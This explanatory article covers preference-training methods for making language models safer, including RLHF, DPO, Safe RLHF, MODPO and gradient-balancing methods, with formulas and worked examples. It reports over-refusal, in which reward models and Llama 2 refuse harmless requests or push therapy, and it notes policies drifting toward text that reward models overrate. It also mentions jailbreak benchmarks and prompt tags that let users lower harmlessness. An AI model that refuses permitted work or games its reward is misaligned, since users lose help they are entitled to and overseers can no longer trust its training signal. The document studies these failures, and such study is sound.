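# Group-relative and multi-objective alternatives to direct preference optimization for making language models safer

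## Background: preference training, DPO and the two goals of safety training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two answers is better. It appeared in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, and developers soon used it to make models both more useful and more likely to refuse harmful requests. Those two aims can conflict, but DPO in its original form can use only one ranking of answers. Some alternatives give each aim its own reward or limit. Others, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), replace the fixed pairs with groups of answers newly generated by the model.

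### From text predictor to preferred answers

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. It gains knowledge and fluency this way, but does not yet reliably do what a user asks. Developers then fine-tune it on written examples of good answers, and then train it on preferences. At this stage researchers call the model the policy and write it as $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

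The usual method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and then ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, each made of two responses to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

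Turning such pairs into a training signal takes an assumption about where preferences come from. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

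Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property.

Developers estimate the hidden scores by training a reward model $r$, which is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. For each pair, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the reward model scores the preferred response much higher than the rejected one.

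Then the policy itself learns, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets the price of separation. Without this KL penalty the policy would tend to drift toward odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, since a reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it saw in training.

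Early RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to maximize the reward. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A second network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect, and the advantage is the actual outcome minus this prediction. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. A big step based on a noisy estimate can ruin the policy, so *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective, which removes the incentive to push the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside the range $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by 20% in a round, there is no incentive to raise it further in that round. PPO also uses a lot of memory. Wang, Ramnath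 and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value function.

### How DPO gets rid of the reward model

DPO keeps the objective above and drops most of the apparatus. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization, and for a single prompt the quantity to minimize is

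$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)-\log Z(x)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. It does not depend on $\pi$, so only the KL term affects which policy is best. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

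Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible answers a probability of one half, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy picks the better answer 73% of the time with $\beta=1$ and more than 99.99% of the time with $\beta=0.1$.

The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it can run backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

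$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the term that nobody could compute cancels. Now put the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\ell(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The DPO loss for one pair is then

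$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

This is an ordinary classification loss. The policy defines the reward implicitly, as $\beta$ times the log-ratio.

When a pair's log-ratios are +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one, the policy gives the preferred response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected response about a twentieth. The gap between the log-ratios is 5. With $\beta=0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the modelled preference is $\sigma(0.1 \times 5)=0.62$ and the loss is $-\log 0.62=0.47$. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero, the preference was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. A large change in probabilities therefore produces a fairly modest change in modelled preference, and reaching 0.9 would take a gap of about 22. A small shift on each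 of a few hundred tokens is enough to produce that gap, because a response's log-ratio adds up over all its tokens.

The size of each update depends on how wrong the implicit reward is. In the example, the pair gets a weight of $\sigma(-0.5)=0.38$; if the log-ratios were swapped, it would get 0.62. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method that raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting, the model wrote summaries made up largely of the word "when".

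DPO performed well in the original experiments. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The largest models tested had 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, but GPT-4 judged only which response was more helpful, so the win rate doesn't measure whether DPO taught a model to refuse anything.

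DPO also changes where the training text comes from. PPO and GRPO learn from responses the policy has just written, with GRPO scoring several of them against their group average. DPO learns from a fixed collection of response pairs, often written by another model. This reduces the compute needed and lets developers reuse public datasets, but the loss doesn't evaluate new responses from the current policy. Rafailov and colleagues recognized part of this problem. When they had no suitable reference model, they first fine-tuned one on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data. Developers can also collect new pairs from the current policy and run DPO again, though this makes the method less simple.

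### Why one ranking is awkward for safety

*Safe RLHF* (2023) shows that rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness can disagree, using the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, so it ranks higher on harmlessness. The other ranks higher on helpfulness because it follows the instruction more completely and is better organized. Both rankings are correct. A labeller who can give only one ranking has to decide how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and the resulting preference pair doesn't record the reason for the choice.

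The instructions to labellers can settle in advance which goal takes priority. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, even for potentially harmful requests, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They acknowledged this mismatch and left the harder design decisions to future work.

Anthropic's researchers kept the two goals apart from the beginning. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers choose the better response in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in conversations designed to provoke the model. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, which means that what they had learned about one goal was misleading for the other.

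Mixing the data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Some of the early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a provoking prompt, and learning to spot such prompts is easier than learning to be useful. The labelling had made this worse. Crowdworkers picked the *more* harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but gave few examples of an excellent reply, such as one that explains why a request is dangerous and tries to talk the person out of it.

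*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports the same conflict in 54 reward models trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The harmlessness-only models preferred the refusal in 98.67% of test pairs where refusal was right, but they preferred the answer in only 5.76% of pairs where a harmless question deserved one. They had learned to prefer refusals more or less regardless of the question. Models trained on both goals often did worse than models trained only on the goal being tested. But these were small models, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and size seems to matter a lot. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The conflict appears at both sizes, but the figures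 from small models probably overstate it for large ones.

DPO inherits all of these problems because its loss takes only a winner and a loser. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) give an example of a model trained with DPO on a naive mix of the two datasets that refused to write harmless code and still produced harmful text. They also propose an ordering of responses that explains some of the trouble. From best to worst, responses are safe and helpful, safe but unhelpful, harmful but too poor to be of use, and harmful and thorough. Greater helpfulness therefore moves a safe response up the order and a harmful one down.

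### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

The obvious remedy is to score each goal separately and combine the scores. The most common combination is still a weighted sum, $r = w_h r_{\text{help}} + w_s r_{\text{safe}}$, with weights that the developer sets in advance. For example, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds up four scores in this way: safe reasoning, absence of malicious content, consistency between reasoning and answer, and usefulness. The sum is a single number, so any method that works with one reward can use it.

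What the sum can't do is easiest to see with invented scores for four responses to one borderline question:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum, weights 0.7 / 0.3 | Sum, weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Sum, weights 0.3 / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Partial answer with a warning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flat refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
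| Rambling answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The rambling answer is less helpful and less safe than the partial one, so there is no reason to choose it. Switching between any two of the other three answers improves one goal and worsens the other. These three form the Pareto front, the set of options for which any alternative that does better on one goal does worse on the other. Researchers apply the same idea to whole models by plotting each model's average helpfulness against its average safety.

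The partial answer is on the front, but no choice of weights ranks it first. As the weight on safety rises, the preferred response switches directly from the full answer to the flat refusal. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.55 on both scores, which is better than the partial answer. It is still a poor safety policy, because half the people who ask get the dangerous answer, and anyone who is refused can ask again.

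A weighted sum also conflicts with the ordering that Zhang and colleagues propose. With positive weights, more helpfulness always raises the total, so the more helpful of two equally unsafe responses scores higher, whereas their ordering ranks it lower. A developer can make the safety weight large enough for every safe response to outscore every unsafe one, but this doesn't change the order of equally unsafe responses. Other ways of combining the scores, or a hard limit on harm, avoid this problem.

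### Measuring harm, over-refusal and lost ability

To test safety, researchers send a trained model a list of harmful prompts and report the harmful-response rate, the share of prompts that get a response judged harmful. Three collections of prompts are often used. HarmBench contains several hundred requests for things like malware or help with weapons, along with a classifier that detects whether a response carries out the request. StrongREJECT grades responses on a scale instead of yes or no. A refusal scores zero, and other responses score higher the more specific and convincing they are, since a model may stop refusing and still produce nothing useful to a criminal. WildJailbreak contains plain harmful requests, harmful requests disguised with tricks collected from real chatbot conversations, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

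A model that refused every request would have a harmful-response rate of zero, so safety evaluations must also measure over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests, usually because they look like harmful ones. The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, including questions such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so a judge model usually labels them, and the results depend partly on what it counts as harmful. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a moderation model to label the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. One of its examples of a harmful question asks for the "f word" in Spanish, and counting a correct answer to that as harmful measures something rather different from help with weapons. The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. When Rafailov and colleagues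 compared summaries from DPO and PPO, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time under one set of instructions and 54% under another that also asked for conciseness. GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as often as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring about its use for judging summaries but is little evidence of how well it judges refusals.

Safety training may also cost a model some of its other abilities. Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax. They took a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, one that writes out its thinking before it answers, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short refusals. The harmful-response rate fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, and average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks, mostly mathematics and science, fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on refusals with longer reasoning cost only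 about 7 points of accuracy but left the harmful-response rate at 30.8%. Sun and colleagues turn the term into a formula:

$$\text{safety tax}=\max\big(0,\;J_r(\theta_0)-J_r(\theta)\big)$$

where $J_r$ is average performance on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ the model before safety training and $\theta$ the model after it. For the short refusals the tax comes to 30.9 points. Some researchers use the term more broadly and include losses in coding or conversation, or unnecessary refusals.

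The definition of the tax in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably", which looks too strong. Bai and colleagues found that preference training lowered the general test scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on questions posed without examples. The steep loss that Huang and colleagues measured may be due in large part to their data, in which every refusal followed the same short, fixed train of thought. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's way of reasoning. On the short-refusal dataset, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while maintaining safety. Across datasets, reasoning suffered more when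 the training text differed more from what the model would have written itself.

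## 2022 to 2023: separate rewards, cost limits and the first multi-objective DPO

In 2022, Bai and colleagues collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, then mixed the two datasets to train one reward model. In 2023, several groups kept the two goals separate for longer, first in reinforcement learning and then in DPO.

### Llama 2: two reward models and a switch

Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train its July 2023 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses and recorded how much better it was. They followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they wrote prompts that might provoke a bad answer and also marked which responses were safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the safety pairs, so the preferred response was often only the less bad one.

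Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. On held-out safety comparisons, the safety model matched the annotators' choices 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, so specializing made only a small difference on safety. On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model scored 56.2% and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Accuracy was modest largely because of pairs that were nearly equal in quality. When annotators had rated one response significantly better, the safety model was right on 94.3% of safety pairs and the helpfulness model on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs.

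PPO needs a single reward for each response. Meta got one by switching between the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$, both of which run from 0 to 1:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag, or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The safety tags marked prompts that might draw an unsafe response, and on those prompts only the safety score counted. On other prompts the helpfulness score counted, unless the safety score fell below 0.15. Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a KL penalty, as in ordinary RLHF.

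This removes one fault of a weighted sum, because a response with a very low safety score gains nothing by being more useful. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt therefore has a fair chance of being rewarded for helpfulness. On a tagged prompt, a careful partial answer earns more reward than a flat refusal only if the safety model scores it higher.

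Meta also tested the effect of more safety data. It kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and raised the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000. The average safety score rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed flat, although Meta used its own reward models to calculate both. Using a classifier that detects refusals, Meta also found that more safety data made the model refuse more harmless prompts, which the average scores had not shown. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but it refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

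### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm instead of a weight

Meta's threshold applies to one response at a time. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University instead limit average harm, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty for harm to meet that limit.

They took their labelling scheme from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset built by an overlapping team. A crowdworker first checks each response against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to child abuse, and marks it safe only if it raises no concern in any of them. The crowdworker then ranks pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they ranked the two separately, on 69.0% of the helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of the safety rankings, against 61.7% when they gave one overall ranking.

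The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. But a limit on cost needs a fixed zero, and rankings alone can't supply one, because they depend only on differences between scores. Dai and colleagues used the safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero point. Let $y_1$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_2$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss is

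$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other two are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. If an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1, the loss is 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs doesn't change the first term but raises the total to 2.18, because the safe response now has a positive cost. Both kinds of label mattered. When the team used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less.

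The policy then has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost at or below a limit $\tau$:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le\tau$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on harm, turns this into one expression:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]-\tau\big)\Big]$$

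If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket after $\lambda$ is positive, and raising $\lambda$ makes the expression arbitrarily large, so that policy can't be the minimum. If a policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative, the best $\lambda$ is zero and only the reward matters. The solution of the combined problem therefore also solves the original one.

Training approaches it by alternating two updates. In the first, PPO samples responses and computes two advantages for them, $A_R$ for reward and $A_C$ for cost. Apart from PPO's clipping, it then treats each response as if its advantage were

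$$\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

A response with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.8 has a combined advantage of 0.4 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, so training makes it more likely. When $\lambda$ is 2, the combined advantage is −0.2 and training makes the response less likely. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the updates from growing with $\lambda$.

The second update changes the multiplier itself:

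$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C}-\tau)$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size, which was 0.04 in the later rounds of training. When $\lambda$ is 1, each update raises it by about 8% if the average cost is 2 points over the limit, and lowers it by about 8% if the cost is 2 points under. The percentage change shrinks with $\lambda$, so when $\lambda$ is 0.1, a cost 2 points over the limit raises it by less than 1%. The penalty therefore recovers slowly after costs have stayed under the limit for a long time. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same rule to multimodal models.

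Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that often answered harmful requests, and went through three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that worked to the data. The share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful, on the team's own evaluation prompts, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In comparisons by human judges, the final model led Alpaca-7B by 364 Elo points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. These are large gains from a weak starting point, and the fresh labels and attack prompts probably account for some of them.

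A more direct test of the multiplier compared it with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's judgments. This is a little surprising, because once the multiplier settles at some value $\lambda^*$, the policy is maximizing the weighted sum $R-\lambda^*C$. A developer who had guessed $\lambda^*$ at the start would be aiming at much the same policy. The advantage must come from the path that training takes, differences in KL penalty strength, or gaps between the seven weights. The clearest practical benefit is that a developer can choose a meaningful limit on harm instead of guessing a weight.

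### What a limit on average cost leaves unprotected

The team first required $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee that, so they constrained the average of $C(x,y)$ instead.

Because the limit applies to the average cost, safe responses can offset dangerous ones. In the second and third rounds the limit was −3. Suppose a policy writes 100 responses, of which 95 have a cost of −4 and five have a cost of +16. The average is exactly −3, so the policy meets the limit and the multiplier doesn't change, although one response in twenty is extremely harmful. A lower limit gives more of a buffer, but safe responses can still offset harmful ones. The training prompts also included some unrelated to safety, and low costs on those count toward the same average. People who want dangerous help don't sample prompts at random but look for the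 ones that produce harmful responses.

The scale of the cost model makes this worse. A cost gap of 2 means that a labeller would call one response more harmful than the other about 88% of the time. The gap measures how reliably people can rank two responses, which isn't directly connected to how much damage either would do. Almost everyone would rank instructions for a nerve agent as worse than an insult, and a vicious insult as worse than a mild one, so both gaps could be 5. Most of a policy's real risk may therefore come from a few responses with only moderately high scores, even if its average cost is low.

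Later researchers changed the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that must hold with high probability, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both still depend on a cost model that detects the severe cases. On test data, the cost models in *Safe RLHF* correctly classified responses as safe or unsafe 95.6% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the next two.

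### MODPO: a second objective inside DPO

Safe RLHF uses PPO, which requires a reward model, a cost model and a critic network for each. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which optimizes a weighted sum of rewards without reinforcement learning.

Take two goals, with a combined reward $w_h r_h + w_s r_s$ for helpfulness and safety, where the weights add up to one. The DPO identity holds for any reward, so it holds for this one. For the best policy,

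$$w_h r_h(x,y)+w_s r_s(x,y)=\beta\,\ell(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\ell(y)$ is again the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Solving for helpfulness gives

$$r_h(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_h}\Big(\beta\,\ell(y)+\beta\log Z(x)-w_s r_s(x,y)\Big)$$

Now suppose there are preference pairs for helpfulness and a trained reward model for safety. The $Z(x)$ term cancels as it does in DPO, and the loss for one helpfulness pair is

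$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_h}\Big(\beta\big[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big]-w_s\big[r_s(x,y_w)-r_s(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\right)$$

The policy learns helpfulness from the pairs, and the safety model adds a margin for each pair to account for safety. Setting $w_h=1$ and $w_s=0$ gives ordinary DPO. Each further goal adds a term to the margin. The method needs only two more lines of code than DPO.

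The margin affects the policy indirectly. Let $\beta$ be 0.1 and both weights 0.5, and suppose the first of two responses is 1 point more helpful and 2 points less safe. Its combined score is 0.5 lower, so the best policy should make it less likely relative to the second, with a gap of −5 between their log-ratios. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, but the margin alone puts the modelled preference for the first response at $\sigma(2)=0.88$. Labellers would choose it only 73% of the time, given its 1-point lead in helpfulness. Over many similar pairs, the labels favouring the second response therefore lower the gap until the prediction matches 73%, which happens at −5.

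On any single pair, however, the loss always pushes the policy toward the response labelled more helpful, and the margin only changes how hard it pushes. If labellers pick the more dangerous response every time because it is much more complete, no opposing labels pull the policy back. MODPO therefore relies on preferences being somewhat noisy, or on the policy carrying over what it learns from one pair to another.

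Each run produces one policy for one pair of weights. To trace a trade-off curve, Zhou and colleagues trained the safety model once, then repeated the second stage with the weight on helpfulness increasing from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Plotting the resulting models' helpfulness against their harmlessness gives an approximate Pareto front. A developer can then pick a point after seeing the whole curve, which is easier than choosing weights in advance. But the underlying reward is still a weighted sum, so there may be no weights for which a careful partial answer scores highest.

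The helpful-harmless experiment used 10,000 examples from *BeaverTails* and started from the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF. In a controlled version, two existing reward models relabelled the data and later scored the results. MODPO's trade-off curve was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning with the same weighted sum. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because exploration during training soon leads a policy to refuse, which is harmless. MODPO also beat two simpler ways of using DPO with both datasets: adding the two DPO losses and averaging the weights of two separately trained models.

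In the experiment with the original human labels, GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because asking GPT-4 to rate how helpful a response was to a harmful request violated its content policy. MODPO again had the better trade-off curve between the two. It took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning, and the difference adds up because each point on the curve requires a separate training run.

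The safety evidence is narrower than it appears from the curves. All the prompts came from attempts to provoke bad answers, and the helpfulness judge was instructed to ignore whether an answer was harmful, so a high helpfulness score can mean a thorough answer to a dangerous question. The experiment shows that the weights move a model along the trade-off as intended, but it doesn't measure over-refusal of ordinary requests, and no humans judged the results.

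### Choosing the trade-off in the prompt

Training a new model for each set of weights is wasteful if one model can learn all of them. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, put the desired trade-off in the prompt, as tags that request a score from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. The model first learns from example answers that carry tags with their actual scores. It then goes through DPO on pairs whose winner depends on the tags. Each response has a total value $\sum_i\omega_i g_i$, where the $\omega_i$ are fixed weights and

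$$g_i=\begin{cases}-\lambda_i\,|p_i-c_i| & \text{if the prompt requests a score } c_i \text{ for goal } i\\ p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the response's actual score and $\lambda_i$ is another fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier. The response with the higher total is the winner. If the prompt requests a helpfulness of 3, a response that scores 3 can beat one that scores 5. For a goal without a tag, a higher score is better.

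Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10 on a separate benchmark for each goal. The harmlessness benchmark consisted of 200 jailbreak prompts.

| Model and tag | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, no tag | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Controllable, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Controllable, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
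| Controllable, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Controllable, best tag for each benchmark | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

The headline result, in the last row, combines three different settings. Achieving it requires knowing in advance whether a prompt is an ordinary question or an attack, which is much of what safety training is supposed to teach the model. With the harmlessness tag on every prompt, the average is lower than for ordinary DPO, and helpfulness drops to 4.09. Combining tags may help, although the evidence here is a single example. Asked how to hide money from the police, the model listed methods when given tags for high helpfulness and honesty, but suggested legal ways to protect wealth when a harmlessness tag was added.

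A user who can write the tags can also lower the model's harmlessness, a risk Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The idea has remained attractive for preferences that belong to the user, such as conciseness, and *One Model for All* (2026) pursues it with reinforcement learning in a single training run.

### Finding a direction that serves both goals

Two methods from 2026 keep DPO's fixed preference pairs but change how training combines the goals at each step. Each goal has its own pairs and its own DPO loss $\mathcal{L}_i$. The gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training moves the model's parameters the opposite way. Training on a weighted sum of the losses moves the parameters against the weighted sum of the gradients, which can lower one loss while raising another.

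A toy model with two weights shows the problem. Suppose the gradient of the helpfulness loss is $(3,0)$ and the gradient of the safety loss is $(-1,1)$. Their average is $(1,\,0.5)$. A small step in the opposite direction lowers the helpfulness loss but raises the safety loss, because the larger helpfulness gradient dominates the average.

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), an older method from engineering optimization, recomputes the mixing weights at each step to find the mixture of gradients with the smallest length. In the example, the weights are about 0.29 and 0.71, and the step lowers both losses at the same rate. A known weakness of MGDA is that a goal close to its optimum has a tiny gradient and so gets nearly all the weight. Training can then stall while other goals are still far from theirs.

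Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, divide each gradient by its loss before choosing the weights, and then apply the weights to the original gradients:

$$c=\arg\min_{c_i\ge 0,\;\sum_i c_i=1}\Big\|\sum_i c_i\frac{g_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\|,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i c_i\,g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A goal with a large remaining loss and a shallow gradient now gets more weight, on the reasoning that it has furthest to go. In a two-dimensional test problem the method reached the optimum in 265 steps, against 1,201 for equal weights, while plain MGDA stalled. The change has a price, though. Because the weights come from one set of vectors and the step uses another, the step no longer has to improve every goal. If the helpfulness loss in the toy example is twice the safety loss, the safety loss goes up again.

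RACO, the method that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, starts from weights $w_i$ that the developer chooses and adds a correction. Let $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$ be the ordinary weighted gradient. The method first finds mixing weights $p$, which add up to one, by minimizing

$$G_p\cdot g_0+\kappa\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|,\qquad G_p=\sum_i p_i g_i$$

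This tends to pick out the goal that $g_0$ is neglecting. It then cuts each $p_i$ down to $w_i$ wherever it is larger, forms the mixture $\tilde{G}$ from the reduced weights, and updates

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(g_0+\kappa\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde{G}}{\|\tilde{G}\|}\right)$$

The constant $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction relative to the weighted gradient. Capping each mixing weight at the developer's weight for that goal stops a goal with a small developer weight from taking over the correction. With developer weights of 0.8 and 0.2, mixing weights of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.2, so the first goal again has the larger share.

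The table below compares the methods on the toy example. Its last two columns show how much each loss falls per unit of step size, and a negative number means the loss rises.

| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in helpfulness loss | Fall in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1.00, 0.50) | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
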